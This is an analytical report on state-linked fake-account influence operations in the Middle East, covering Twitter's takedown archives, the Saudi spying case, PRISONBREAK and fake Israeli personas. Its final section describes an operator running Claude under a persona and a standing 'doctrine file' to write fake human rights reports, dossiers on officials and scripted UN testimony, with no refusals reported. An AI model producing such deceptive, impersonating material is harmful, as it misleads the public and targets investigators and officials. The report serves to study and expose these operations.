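| Turkey | 1 | 7,340 | 36.9 million | 5,000 |
| Iran | 7 | 6,787 | 9.1 million | 1,300 |
| Egypt and the UAE, in one case with Saudi Arabia | 2 | 5,621 | 36.5 million | 6,500 |

### Smaat's prayers, doughnuts and politics

Twitter disclosed nearly all the Saudi accounts in one announcement. On 20 December 2019 it said it had suspended more than 88,000 accounts and traced them to Smaat, a social media marketing company in Riyadh. It published data on 5,929 of them.

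It is unclear how well the 5,929 accounts in Twitter's dataset represent the full network of 88,000. Twitter called them the "core portion", but said in the same announcement that the dataset included a random sample of the network's fake and spammy accounts. A random sample would resemble the whole network, but a core would probably be more political, so nobody outside the company can tell how many of the 88,000 accounts did political work.

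Stanford Internet Observatory's *Analyzing a Twitter Takedown Originating in Saudi Arabia* covers the 32 million posts in the dataset. The accounts published large amounts of religious, sports and poetry content, mostly by automation. About 7% of their posts came from apps that appeared to exist for sending religious messages. One app, du3a.org, posts a prayer to each subscriber's account every hour. Darwish and colleagues had found that many ordinary Arabic-speaking users subscribe to similar services, so an hourly prayer does not make an account look suspicious.

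Other accounts posted weather updates, apparently to bury the political messages, according to DW's *Twitter cuts some 6,000 Saudi-linked accounts*. DiResta, Grossman and colleagues at Stanford wrote in *Analysis of Twitter Takedown of State-Backed Operation* (2019) that the harmless posts at first made it hard for them to judge what the accounts were.

Smaat's accounts also advertised, and its website listed Coca-Cola, Toyota and Dunkin' Donuts among its clients. Dunkin' Donuts caused a scandal when it used a four-finger hand gesture to show how cheap its coffee was, because the Muslim Brotherhood uses the same gesture. Smaat's accounts defended the company while posing as ordinary customers.

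Thousands of posts from the Saudi-linked accounts denied that Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman was involved in Khashoggi's murder. Some accounts claimed to belong to Qataris mistreated by their government. Stanford researchers counted 78 hashtags about Qatar. A smaller English-language effort addressed President Donald Trump and urged regime change in Iran, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Purged Saudi Government-backed Twitter Accounts Urged U.S.-Led Regime Change in Iran* (2019).

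Twitter called this a "state-backed information operation", but it gave weak evidence that the state was involved. It said that Smaat managed accounts for many government departments and had run the fake accounts on its clients' behalf, possibly without telling them. A ministry, or a commercial client such as Coca-Cola, could have paid for publicity without asking how Smaat produced it.

Internal emails show how Twitter chose its words. *Twitter Minimized Saudi Spy Infiltration, New Emails Show* (Fang, 2023) reports that Smaat had spent about $4 million on Twitter advertising in 2019. One executive worried that advertisers would feel they had to take sides. Another suggested changing "connected with the Saudi government" to "originating in Saudi Arabia", and Twitter published the softer phrase but kept "state-backed". The emails suggest that commercial worries affected how Twitter described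 the network, but not that Twitter invented its link to the Saudi government.

### The spying case

Six weeks before the Smaat announcement, US prosecutors had charged three men with acting as illegal agents of Saudi Arabia. Ahmad Abouammo had managed Twitter's media partnerships in the Middle East, and Ali Alzabarah had been an engineer at the company. Ahmed Almutairi allegedly carried messages between them and Saudi officials. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees and a Saudi National Charged*, the officials wanted the email addresses, phone numbers, internet addresses and birth dates of users who had criticised the government. Such records help Twitter trace fake networks, but they can also be used to find out who an anonymous critic is and where they live.

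The FBI accused Alzabarah of looking up more than 6,000 accounts in 2015. He flew to Saudi Arabia the day after Twitter's managers confronted him, and prosecutors believe Almutairi is there too. Only Abouammo has stood trial. Prosecutors said he passed on information about two dissidents in return for a $42,000 watch and two transfers of $100,000. A San Francisco jury convicted him in 2022, and a judge sentenced him to three and a half years.

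In June 2026 the US Supreme Court unanimously overturned one of Abouammo's convictions, for falsifying a document to obstruct the FBI. He had made the fake invoice at home in Seattle, so prosecutors should have tried him for it there. The ruling did not affect his convictions for fraud and for acting as a foreign agent (Raymond, 2026, *US Supreme Court overturns ex-Twitter employee’s obstruction conviction in Saudi spy case*). Abouammo had left prison in June 2025, while his appeal was under way.

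Almutairi, who also uses the name Ahmed Aljbreen, links the case to Smaat. An FBI complaint said that he controlled a Saudi marketing company that worked for the royal family, and a LinkedIn profile under the name Ahmed Aljbreen listed his job as running Smaat. According to The Business Standard's *Twitter suspends accounts linked to Saudi spying case*, Twitter and the Justice Department would not confirm that the two were the same man, but a federal source told reporters that US law enforcement believed they were. The Stanford researchers treat them as the same man.

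If Almutairi, whom prosecutors accuse of working for Saudi officials, also ran Smaat, the firm behind the fake accounts, the Saudi state is more likely to have been involved. The trial did not test this because it concerned private data taken in 2014 and 2015, and Almutairi has never answered the charges. Twitter learned of the intrusion in late 2015. Its spokesman declined to say why the company took until 2019 to suspend Smaat's accounts.

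Smaat's website also listed SaudiNews50 as one of its projects. SaudiNews50 was the first account to use the hashtag "Agents of the Embassies". It was still active after the suspensions and had millions of followers.

### Emirati accounts and a hashtag about Libya

Twitter had announced its Emirati datasets three months earlier, in September 2019. The larger one held 4,248 accounts that operated only from the UAE, often under false identities, and mostly posted about Qatar and the war in Yemen. Twitter did not name a company or government office behind them. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, summarises an analysis by Jones, who found more than a million posts and reposts, by human trolls and possibly bots, that attacked Qatar, Iran and the Houthis and supported the Saudi-led war in Yemen.

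These accounts averaged only about 300 posts each. An account with that total could have broken the 144-posts-a-day rule for two days at most.

The smaller dataset had 271 accounts from the UAE and Egypt. According to Al-Bab (2019), Twitter said DotDev, a private technology company working in both countries, had created and managed them. The accounts targeted Qatar and Iran and amplified messages that supported the Saudi government. The Stanford researchers found that DotDev had an Emirati web address but had advertised jobs only in Egypt. In Good Authority, Jones dismissed the September suspensions as a token gesture, given how many bots had attacked Qatar in 2017.

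One of the best-documented discoveries involves a hashtag attacking Libya's prime minister, Fayez al-Sarraj, who signed an agreement with Turkey on maritime borders in November 2019. On 8 December an account whose owner claimed to be a Qatari in hiding started the hashtag, "Sarraj the traitor of Libya". The owner used it three times in eleven minutes while replying to or quoting well-known commentators, apparently hoping that one of them would repeat it. Within minutes three other accounts had posted it with similar pictures.

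In *Blame it on Iran, Qatar, and Turkey*, H. Grossman and colleagues (2020) traced 2,429 posts from 993 accounts over a few days. A quarter of the posts fell within a single two-hour period on 10 December. Some of the pictures followed the same design as pictures from the DotDev accounts. The researchers, at the Stanford Internet Observatory, alerted Twitter, which had suspended many of the accounts by 13 December. A search for the hashtag found 212 posts from 9 December before the suspensions and 15 afterwards.

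The hashtag never became popular. About a thousand accounts used it, most of them once, but news sites covered it as though it were widespread, a practice Grossman and colleagues call "hashtag laundering". One Egyptian site reported that large numbers of angry Libyans were using the hashtag. Twitter later suspended every account whose post the article had reproduced.

The Libyan commander Khalifa Haftar, whom Egypt, the UAE and Saudi Arabia supported against Sarraj, announced a new offensive on Tripoli on 12 December. A similar hashtag campaign had coincided with his first attack in April. The researchers suggest that somebody may have coordinated the hashtag with his forces. The agreement with Turkey is enough to explain the December hashtag, but the timing is harder to dismiss as coincidence because it happened twice in a year.

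Twitter used the tip to find a network of 5,350 accounts with 36.5 million posts, which it published in April 2020. The network had links to both DotDev and Smaat, which connected operations that had looked separate in 2019. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Analysis of April 2020 Twitter takedowns* reports that Twitter believed several marketing firms had created the accounts.

More of the accounts claimed to be in Sudan than anywhere else, and their profiles were exaggeratedly patriotic. The accounts blamed Iran, Qatar and Turkey for the troubles of whatever country they claimed to be in, and some posts blamed those three countries for the disappearance of Malaysia Airlines Flight 370. The network used the hashtag "loan repayment" more than 300,000 times and "Riyadh cleaning company" 110,000 times, while it mentioned Haftar about 9,000 times in 2019. Like Smaat's accounts, these seem to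 have worked for paying customers most of the time.

### The editor of El Fagr

Twitter published the Egyptian dataset on the same day in April 2020. It tied the 2,541 accounts to El Fagr, a sensationalist weekly newspaper in Cairo, and said outside information indicated that the network took direction from the Egyptian government. Twitter did not identify its source. NDTV reported that Mina Salah, the paper's online managing editor, told AFP that El Fagr was loyal to the state but took instructions from nobody.

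The network's link to the newspaper El Fagr is much stronger than its link to the government. The dataset included El Fagr's own accounts, one of which had 867,000 followers. DiResta, Kheradpir and Miller (2020) found in *The World is Swimming in a Sea of Rumors* that the network reposted the editor-in-chief, Mostafa Thabet, more than 100,000 times. Facebook had also removed a network in October 2019 and linked it to El Fagr in its own investigation. Nothing comparable supports the claim that the government directed the network, and a loyal editor could have run it without orders.

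DiResta and colleagues describe a division of labour in which three to six accounts posted the same text almost simultaneously, without interacting with one another, and a wider group then reposted them all. On 26 April 2017, three weeks before Iran's presidential election, for example, 20 accounts reposted the same message within minutes. It linked to an article falsely reporting that Iran was on the brink of revolution. Most of the 20 accounts were opened between 4 and 12 April.

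Political posts were a small part of the output. The researchers found 53,281 Arabic posts about Iran, less than 1% of the dataset, and 20,103 about Somalia. The accounts shared 776,910 links to the prayer app du3a.org.

The posts on Somalia concerned the port of Berbera in Somaliland, a breakaway region. Somalia's president, Mohamed Abdullahi Mohamed, known as Farmajo, had stayed neutral in the Qatar blockade, and in March 2018 he opposed a deal for an Emirati state company to expand the port. As the parties finalised the deal, the hashtag #FarmajoTearingSomaliaApart appeared 2,616 times in two days. In April, a hashtag accusing Qatar of tampering with Somalia's security appeared 10,880 times in the accounts' posts. One post linked to a video of a Somali man reciting a love poem to the UAE.

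Few people seem to have noticed the posts in the dataset, which drew less than one like, reply or repost on average. The most popular post about Iran got 73 likes, though El Fagr's main account published it.

### Turkish and Iranian accounts

In June 2020 Twitter attributed 7,340 accounts to the youth wing of Turkey's ruling Justice and Development Party (AKP). Grossman, Akis and colleagues (2020), in *Political Retweet Rings and Compromised Accounts*, found that the network mostly addressed people inside Turkey. It promoted the AKP and attacked two opposition parties. Its accounts reposted one another in rings, and some batches of fake accounts covered only one issue.

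The accounts promoted the 2017 referendum that increased President Recep Tayyip Erdogan's powers, according to Duvar English's *Twitter discloses, removes accounts linked to Turkish gov't used for propaganda* (2020). Some posted in English to defend Turkey's October 2019 offensive in north-eastern Syria. The network also spread cryptocurrency spam.

A significant number of the 7,340 accounts were stolen from organisations that criticised Erdogan, and Twitter said that the network's operators had repeatedly tried to hack such groups. The stolen accounts' older posts may be opposition posts, so counting every post in the archive as government propaganda could misclassify them. Al-Monitor (2020) reported that the Turkish government reacted angrily to Twitter's announcement.

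Twitter released more datasets for Iran than for any other country in the region. Between October 2018 and February 2021, it announced seven Iranian networks totaling 8,508 accounts, although Fawzi and colleagues found only 6,787 in the files, a gap they attribute to redundancies. One network of 1,666 accounts shared world news slanted in Iran's favor, and 248 accounts focused on Israel. Another 2,865 used invented identities to join political discussions in Iran and abroad. In October 2020, Twitter reported 104 accounts that had amplified posts about racial justice in the United States after the murder of George Floyd.

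### Quran and Hadith in 124 million posts

Researchers had mostly treated the religious posts in these archives as camouflage. Fawzi and colleagues asked whether some of these posts carried a political message. They searched all 15 datasets for passages from the Quran and the Hadith, the collected reports of what Muhammad said and did.

To find Quran verses, the researchers kept only Arabic posts and searched for phrases that usually introduce or close a quotation, such as "God said". They then split each post at punctuation marks and line breaks, and counted a piece as a match if it had more than three words and appeared word for word in a verse.

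People quote the Hadith less exactly, so that search had to allow for variation. Fawzi and colleagues took posts with the phrase "The Messenger of God said" and compared each one with two standard collections using Jaccard similarity, which is the amount of text two passages share divided by all the distinct text in both. A post and a hadith that share 8 pieces of text and contain 20 different pieces between them score 0.4. The researchers accepted the best match if it scored above 0.35.

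In a manual check of 100 results from each search, all 100 Hadith posts and 95 of the Quran posts were correct. The searches miss more posts than they wrongly include, and the Hadith method finds only about 75% of quotations.

The researchers found about 59,000 posts with Quran verses and 260,000 with hadiths, together about 0.26% of the 124 million. These counts miss much of the religious material. In the Egyptian dataset, for example, they counted about 63,000 such posts, but there were 776,910 links to du3a.org. Many of the app's messages are probably prayers, which are neither Quran verses nor hadiths.

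To find political posts, the researchers searched the results for the names of countries, leaders and groups, such as Qatar, Erdogan and the Houthis, which left 3,973 posts. One Arabic speaker read them all and sorted them into support for a state or its allies, attacks on opponents, and posts with no political message. A second reader coded a random 5%, and the two agreed very closely (Cohen's kappa was 0.91). Many of the posts were not political, partly because some of the names occur in scripture. "Salman", for example, is also the name of a companion of Muhammad.

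Saudi accounts mostly used scripture to support their rulers and justify the war in Yemen. One post quoted a hadith that promises salvation to two eyes, one that weeps for fear of God and one that keeps watch at night in his cause. It ended with a hashtag about "our soldiers" bombing Iranian militias, implying that the watchful eye belonged to a Saudi soldier.

The Egyptian accounts praised the army and the police, and quoted a hadith about treating Egypt's inhabitants well to show solidarity with Christians after terrorist attacks. The Emirati and Iranian accounts devoted more of their political posts to attacks. Iran's accounts supported the Houthis and Hezbollah and condemned Saudi Arabia. The hadiths they quoted most often stressed unity among Muslims of all countries and the virtues of figures whom Shia revere.

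The clearest example is a verse, used by both sides, about God destroying a society whose elite disobeys him. The verse names no country, so an operator only had to add a hashtag to direct it at one. Saudi accounts quoted it against Qatar, often with complaints about corruption and the cost of the 2022 World Cup. An Iranian account quoted it to predict that the new Saudi Arabia would be the shortest-lived country in history.

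Fawzi and colleagues also conclude, on weaker evidence, that the whole pattern of quotation reflects each state's agenda. For example, they connect the verse the Egyptian accounts shared most, Job's plea to God in his suffering, with the country's economic troubles. But people say this prayer for many reasons, and DiResta and colleagues found that apps had posted most of the religious content in the same dataset, so the choice of verse may reflect an app's library. Fawzi and colleagues had no group of ordinary accounts from the same years for comparison and relied on earlier studies of other periods.

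Few of the religious posts appear to have been political. Only about one in 80 contained a political name, and many of those were not political. A short list of names will miss some political messages, but most of the quotations could still have served as camouflage or as an easy way to keep an account active.

### Who is missing from the archives

Twitter could publish only the networks it had caught. The only Arab countries in the datasets that Fawzi and colleagues used are Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Egypt. Qatar is absent, although Nimmo found pro-Qatar bots in 2017. Commercial operators may have run those bots, or Twitter may never have found the operator or been able to prove a link to the state. Twitter's archives are therefore a poor basis for ranking governments by how much they manipulate the platform.

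Twitter's datasets also leave out accounts that it caught. The dataset that resulted from the hashtag about Sarraj includes none of the accounts that first spread it. It also lacks the account that used the hashtag most, 88 times, even though Twitter suspended that account. The archive omits al-Qahtani's posts and most of Smaat's 88,000 accounts.

Researchers also cannot use Twitter's archives to measure what share of the region's pro-government speech comes from bots, because the archives contain only suspended accounts. Abrahams and Leber could accept all of Twitter's attributions and still argue that most supporters on a large hashtag were real people.

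Researchers with Twitter's files could check part of its reasoning by looking for accounts that were created around the same time and posted identical text, but they usually could not check the link to a government. SC Media noted in 2022, in a report on a pro-American network, that the datasets from Twitter and Meta, Facebook's owner, left out the technical details of the companies' investigations.

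### The end of the releases

Twitter published only one update in 2021 before December, when it announced that it would stop releasing datasets to the public. It cited technical problems and the risk some disclosures posed to the physical safety of its employees. From 2022, it would share new data only with approved members of the Twitter Moderation Research Consortium.

In August 2022 Twitter also stopped naming the state or organisation it held responsible, and gave only the country where a network seemed to originate. It said operations had become harder to attribute and that the change would let it disclose more of them. In a case like Smaat, researchers would have received the accounts and the country, Saudi Arabia, but would have had to identify the firm themselves.

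The consortium had accepted about 50 researchers when Elon Musk bought Twitter on 27 October 2022. Nearly all of the 10 to 15 employees who worked on the consortium then left, according to Dang (2023), in *Twitter research group stall complicates compliance with new EU law*. Former employees said Twitter had been preparing at least a dozen more datasets. By January 2023, members had received nothing for at least two months, and the Stanford team no longer had a contact at the company.

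European law now requires large platforms to give researchers access to public data. In December 2025 the European Commission found that X had failed to do so and had obstructed researchers who applied, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. The Commission gave the company 90 working days to fix the problem.

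## Fake accounts in the conflict between Israel and Iran, 2025 and 2026

Twitter's archives had included an Iranian network that focused on Israel, but by 2025 the company no longer published such archives. When Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, starting a twelve-day war, researchers who found fake accounts had to judge who ran them from publicly visible information. They documented networks aimed at Israelis and at Iranians.

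### The PRISONBREAK accounts

*We Say You Want a Revolution* (Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues, 2025) describes 53 fake accounts on X that posed as Iranians and urged others to overthrow the government. Citizen Lab, which published the report, calls the network PRISONBREAK. Darren Linvill of Clemson University found the first 37 accounts. They posted at the same hours, used X's website rather than its phone app, hid their owners' faces and shared identical strings of hashtags. They opened in 2023, and almost all stayed silent until January 2025.

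Of the 53 accounts, 23 were opened in August 2023 and nine more in September. The researchers write that all of them were opened in 2023, but their list includes one from February 2025. Only about 0.5% of the network's posts date from before 2025, and those were all reposts. As in the Qatar crisis, the operator may have bought old accounts, so the operation could be newer than the accounts.

About half of the accounts had registered with the same email provider, which the researchers could not identify because X hides most of the address. This is the best evidence that the accounts belong together, because Linvill had not used it to pick them, unlike the posting hours and use of the website, which were part of why he picked the first 37. However, a bulk seller of accounts might also register them all with one provider.

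The researchers think a professional team ran the accounts from desks, which would make them sockpuppets rather than bots. Much of what the team posted was also fake. The team shared a screenshot of a BBC Persian article about officials fleeing the country, which the BBC said it had never published. It also shared a video in which AI-generated versions of three Iranian singers called for a revolution. All three singers had gone to prison for supporting the 2022 protests.

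### The bombing of Evin prison

On 23 June 2025, the day before the ceasefire, Israel bombed Evin prison in Tehran, where Iran holds many political prisoners. Iranian authorities put the number of dead at 80. Fittarelli and colleagues compared the network's posts with Human Rights Watch's estimate of when the strikes took place. In Tehran time, the sequence was as follows:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
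| 11:17 | The strikes begin |
| 11:52 | A PRISONBREAK account first mentions an explosion at Evin |
| 12:05 | Another posts an AI-made video of a strike on the prison's entrance |
| 12:06 | The first apparently genuine video of the aftermath appears on X |
| 12:09 | Another PRISONBREAK account claims to have heard the explosions |
| 12:18 | The strikes end |
| 12:36 | The network starts calling on people to go to the prison and free the inmates |

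Several international news outlets republished the 12:05 video as real before BBC Persian called it fabricated. Israel's foreign minister, Gideon Sa'ar, reposted it about an hour after it appeared and never retracted the post.

The researchers conclude that the operators probably knew about the attack beforehand. The fake video came out while bombs were still falling, and a second, professionally edited one followed within an hour of the last strike. They consider it highly unlikely that anyone could have prepared the videos so quickly without advance knowledge.

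But the strikes had been going on for almost 49 minutes when the first video appeared. Video generators available in June 2025 could make a short clip in minutes, so a team that heard about the first explosion online might have had time to make it. Fittarelli and colleagues accept that this is possible but think it less likely. They report no post about Evin from before 11:17, which would have been much stronger evidence of preparation. The second video is harder to explain without preparation because it combined AI-made scenes with what looked like real footage of guards abusing prisoners.

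### Bought reposts and few real readers

The calls to go to Evin drew almost no response from real users, except for the post with the second video, which got 46,000 views and more than 3,500 likes. Security forces took control of the area that afternoon.

Between 20 and 22 June, the network had also asked Iranians to shout "Death to Khamenei" from their balconies at 8 p.m. each night. It posted at least nine videos of people supposedly doing so, which got 20,000 to 60,000 views each, far more than its posts usually did. At least some of the videos were recycled. One account claimed to have filmed its own neighbourhood on 21 June, but its video was a cropped, recoloured copy of one that an unrelated account had posted six days earlier.

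The view counts do not measure how many Iranians watched the posts or were persuaded by them. The network shared its posts with discussion groups on X, including one whose 17,600 members promise to follow one another. One post that passed 25,000 views drew few likes or replies. The video of the singers had 466 views on YouTube when the researchers checked, although the network had shared the link with groups with more than 15,000 members.

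The operators may also have paid for reposts. The researchers looked at who had reposted a message by @TelAviv_Tehran, an account that openly uses an AI-generated woman as its reporter and promotes friendship between Israelis and Iranians. They could see 83 of the 163 accounts that had reposted it, and 70 of these looked like accounts that sell engagement. All 70 had also reposted PRISONBREAK. From this and matching videos, the researchers concluded with medium confidence that @TelAviv_Tehran and the network coordinated at least partly. Two customers of the same seller would share reposters too, so the matching videos are the better evidence.

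### How Citizen Lab reached Israel

Citizen Lab says it "cannot conclusively attribute" the network. It calls an Israeli government agency, or a subcontractor working under its close supervision, "the hypothesis most consistent with the available evidence". It rates this as highly likely, a US agency as medium-high, and any other government as unlikely. Citizen Lab set ten pieces of evidence against the three possibilities:

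| Evidence | Israel | United States | Another government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew of Israeli strikes in advance | Fits | Unclear | Does not fit |
| Timed posts to match the strikes | Fits | Unclear | Does not fit |
| Skilled use of AI video | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Consistent use of Persian | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Calls for an uprising | Fits | Fits | Unclear |
| Coordination with a pro-Israel account | Fits | Unclear | Does not fit |
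| Activity began the day before Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025 | Fits | Unclear | Unclear |
| Posting hours match a Middle Eastern working day | Fits | Unclear | Fits some |
| Resembles campaigns that others attribute to Israel | Fits | Does not fit | Does not fit |
| Sa'ar reposted the Evin video | Fits | Unclear | Does not fit |

All ten clues are consistent with Israeli responsibility, but they are not all independent, because the first is inferred from the second. Sa'ar's repost adds little, since the same video had fooled news editors. The resemblance to other Israeli campaigns is weak evidence against US responsibility, because allies with the same enemy may well use similar propaganda. Citizen Lab's text describes Sa'ar's repost, the pro-Israel account and the posting hours as inconsistent with US responsibility, but its table marks all three as unclear.

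The larger gap is that every hypothesis involves a government, which leaves out Iranian exiles. They also write good Persian, want an uprising and can buy AI tools, and some of them favour Israel. But they would be much less likely to know when Israel was going to bomb a prison. The case for ruling them out therefore depends on whether the operators really had advance notice, and the evidence for that is suggestive but not decisive. Israel still seems most likely to be responsible, given how closely the posts followed its military campaign.

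Citizen Lab sent X the list of accounts on 30 September 2025 and had received no answer when it published. Its report includes no response from the Israeli government.

### Rebecca Elia and Daniel Omer

For months before Israel's election on 27 October 2026, researchers warned about fake accounts posing as Israelis. *Fake Israelis, real danger* (Feuer, 2026) describes one called Rebecca Elia, supposedly a 34-year-old football fan from Tel Aviv who hated Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. Feuer, a journalist, had 45 Facebook friends in common with the account, including other journalists and academics. Its posts regularly received hundreds of likes and shares.

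Another persona, "Daniel Omer", posted a picture on X of Netanyahu and his wife surrounded by menacing soldiers. The caption predicted that they would end like the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceausescu and his wife, whom soldiers executed in 1989, and added, "It's them or us." Netanyahu's supporters shared the picture widely as proof that his opponents were inciting violence, so it did not need a bot network to spread. FakeReporter, an Israeli group that tracks fake accounts, found that the account appeared to be part of an Iranian operation (Ifrah, 2026, *Israel unprepared for foreign interference in election campaign, experts warn*).

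Most of the networks that Feuer describes attacked the right-wing government. They also undermined trust in the Central Elections Committee, accused the police of violence and encouraged Israelis to emigrate. Others addressed settlers in the West Bank or Arab citizens. In December 2025, FDD described one operation that had invented three organisations: a joint Arab-Jewish charity, a Palestinian nationalist news outlet and a cultural outlet. They posted about real grievances: the war in Gaza, civil rights and unsolved crime in Arab towns.

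During the war, the fake accounts shifted to spreading fear. Ynetnews' *Iran’s propaganda machine is already operating inside Israel — in Hebrew* describes profiles such as "Miriam Kozak", which presented the war as a political manoeuvre by Israel's leaders and Trump. In June 2026, Israel's Diaspora Ministry reported dozens of fake Iranian accounts that exaggerated war damage, according to Israel National News' *Iranian online accounts exposed for impersonating Israelis* (2026).

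### How investigators linked the personas to Iran

FakeReporter identified a network of about 60 profiles, most of them on Facebook, with more than 18,000 posts in total, according to JNS's *Fake accounts run by Iran seek to sow discord among Israelis*. The operators had taken the profiles offline to avoid detection, then brought them back under new names.

Profile pictures exposed some of the fake accounts. Ynetnews' *The network of fake online profiles targeting Israeli society* reports that one persona, who claimed to spend much of her time in Tel Aviv, used a photograph of a Canadian high school student. She also sometimes mixed up masculine and feminine words, which native Hebrew speakers rarely do. For another persona, "Liyal Tal", the operators had altered a face with AI so that nobody could find the original. "Rebecca Elia" kept inviting people to "Patriotic Israelis", a Telegram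 group created by another fake profile. Iranian propaganda appeared there beside comments from Israelis who did not know what kind of group they had joined.

These clues are good evidence that the people were invented. The propaganda in the Telegram group points to Iran, but the stolen photographs and bad grammar would fit a Russian operator equally well. FakeReporter attributes most of the campaigns to Iran and some to Russia. Another network, Isnad, spread doctored pictures of burning Israeli buildings in June 2025. Ifrah reports that an exiled Egyptian activist founded it and that it calls itself a grassroots movement, while the Israeli news site Mako (2026) associates it with the Muslim Brotherhood.

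Israeli officials were more definite about Iran's role in general than about particular accounts. In *The National Response to Foreign Influence in the Digital Sphere* (2026), the State Comptroller of Israel said that Iran leads the attempts to influence Israeli opinion, and found that as of March 2026 Israel had no national policy on the problem and no authority in charge of it. According to *How Iran is preparing to influence Israel's elections* (Citrinowicz, 2026), David Zini, the director of the domestic security agency Shin Bet, told a parliamentary committee in July that Iranian operations had already begun.

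Shin Bet announced on 22 October that it had removed several accounts for trying to influence the vote, but it did not say which countries were behind them. *Iran-Linked Accounts Pose as Israelis Before Vote, Researchers Say* (Rad, 2026) reports that outside researchers pointed to Iran. A few days later the police removed more accounts from X, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Police remove X accounts involved in attempting to influence election*. Ifrah's article includes no reply from Iran to FakeReporter's accusations.

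### Hundreds of thousands of Israelis

FakeReporter's head, Achiya Schatz, told Ynetnews that the network had reached hundreds of thousands of Israelis, and "Miriam Kozak" had millions of views. These numbers are larger than PRISONBREAK's, but they too measure exposure, not persuasion. The view count can also include the same person more than once.

FakeReporter says that nearly one-fifth of the campaigns it identified produced material that Israeli media reported as genuine. The share among all campaigns is probably lower, because those that reach the news are easier to notice.

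The operators also ran groups for real supporters of Israeli politicians. FakeReporter warned every member of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, about an Iranian-run fan group for one lawmaker. The group stayed online despite repeated alerts to Meta and Israeli cyber officials, according to Ynetnews' *Foreign-run social media ‘sleeper cells’ trying to sway upcoming elections, watchdog warns*. Its members could be sincere supporters, which makes the group useful to whoever controls it and hard to detect from its posts.

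### Fake Iranians who supported Netanyahu

On election day, a network of accounts posing as Iranians encouraged Israelis to support Netanyahu, according to Radio Farda's summary of findings by the Israeli newspaper *Haaretz*. The Palestine News Network reported that accounts promoting him had earlier taken part in an influence campaign against Iran. That campaign may not have been PRISONBREAK, because Citizen Lab mentions other campaigns against the Iranian government that journalists have attributed to Israel.

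The Iranian state broadcaster Press TV reported hundreds of accounts in *Fake X accounts posing as Iranians campaigned for Netanyahu during Israeli elections* (2026). Iran's government, which others accuse of running fake Israeli accounts, had an obvious interest in publicising the story, but the finding came from an Israeli newspaper.

### Hours, minutes and silences

Posting times can help locate an operator, and researchers also used PRISONBREAK's to argue for foreknowledge. The network became active at about 9:30 a.m. Tehran time, slowed after 6:30 p.m. and was nearly silent after 12:30 a.m. In Israel, which is half an hour behind Tehran in summer, the busier hours would be a working day of roughly nine to six. In Washington they would run from 2 a.m. to 11 a.m., so a team there would have had to work nights.

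Posting hours cannot show whether an operator was in Israel or a neighbouring country, and an operator anywhere who wanted to pass for an Iranian would post during the Iranian day. Citizen Lab says that real users post at random times, but real people sleep too. The slowdown in the early evening is more suspicious, because people with jobs have more time for politics after work. Counting posts by weekday might help locate the operator, since the weekend is Friday and Saturday in Israel and Saturday and Sunday in the United States.

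Timing offers no comparable test of foreknowledge for the accounts posing as Israelis, because they commented on quarrels that everyone in Israel already knew about. Shared pauses in posting are more useful evidence. Cyabra, a company that sells detection of fake accounts and so profits from finding such networks, studied 5,083 accounts that discussed Scottish independence on X and judged about 26% of them fake. The Forward reports that the fake accounts stopped for 16 days when the 2025 war disrupted Iran's communications, then returned with openly pro-Iranian posts. A shared pause that matches an outage in one country is strong evidence that the operators were there, much as the simultaneous stops in the Syrian botnet of 2012 pointed to a single controller. It does not show whether the operators worked for the government.

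The same test can be applied to PRISONBREAK, whose supposed residents of Tehran kept posting through the war. If ordinary connections were down on those days, many of them were probably somewhere else, though real footage from Evin still reached X within the hour. The test also makes it harder to attribute the Hebrew-language networks to Iran. Ynetnews' *Without firing a single shot* describes how FakeReporter discovered networks that targeted Israelis with deepfakes at the height of that war. Their operators either had connections that the people running the fake Scottish accounts lacked or were not in Iran.

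## The campaigns against the Muslim Brotherhood and Qatar, 2023 to 2026

Researchers who traced the fake Israelis and Iranians had only finished posts to work from. On 10 September 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, described an operation against the Muslim Brotherhood that it had seen while the operator was still drafting. Seven weeks later, two researchers published a study of a paid advertising campaign against Qatar. Qatar's critics often accuse it of backing the Brotherhood, but the two operations used different methods, and the evidence about who ran them points to different countries.

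### Deadshot

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) labels the first operation GTG-84002. GTG stands for Generative Threat Group, the company's term for people who abuse AI. One person ran the operation through a Claude account.

Chat models don't normally remember earlier conversations, so the operator ran Claude on a private platform with a file of standing instructions, which Anthropic calls the master doctrine file. The file gave Claude a persona, "Deadshot", and a mission: "a coordinated transatlantic and regional operation to dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood globally". Claude worked on that mission over hundreds of sessions. "Deadshot" was a role for Claude to play in those sessions, not one of the operation's fake social media personas.

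The operator would give Claude a real event and the doctrine file and have it write a finished document from them. Some of the documents looked like intelligence briefings, and several were meant for senior UAE officials. Others were human rights reports. The operator had created a front organisation for these that copied the identity of a real Swiss one, and the front published reports that Anthropic says a state had written. The operator also built personal files on 18 members of the European Parliament and on prominent journalists.

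The operator paid for about 300 fake influencer accounts, which spread the message on social media. On 4 June 2026, accounts on X posted nearly identical graphics under the hashtag #SudanIslamists, linking the Sudanese Brotherhood to instability in the region. In its internal reports, the operation described the network's "independence" as its "greatest strategic asset".

Anthropic describes Claude refusing requests in several other cases. For example, it resisted parts of a fabricated dossier on a Malaysian opposition politician. Anthropic mentions no refusals in the GTG-84002 case, perhaps because human rights reports and UN speeches are ordinary requests. The problem with these documents was whose names they carried, which a model may not be able to detect from the text alone.

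### Testimony on Sudan

Sudan's army has been at war with the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces (RSF) since April 2023. UN experts and others have accused the UAE of supporting the RSF, and the UAE denies it, according to Al-Monitor's *Anthropic says UAE-linked AI op targeted UN experts over Sudan* (2026). A week before Anthropic's report, a UN fact-finding mission said that private companies, middlemen and recruiters in countries including the UAE had helped supply the RSF with personnel and weapons.

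GTG-84002's operator compiled dossiers on UN special rapporteurs who had criticised the UAE's conduct in Sudan. Special rapporteurs are independent investigators who report to the Human Rights Council. The operator also used the identity of a real Sudanese human rights organisation and wrote full testimony for two people to deliver at the Council's 62nd session. Neither speech was to mention the UAE, and delegates would have taken the speakers for independent local witnesses.

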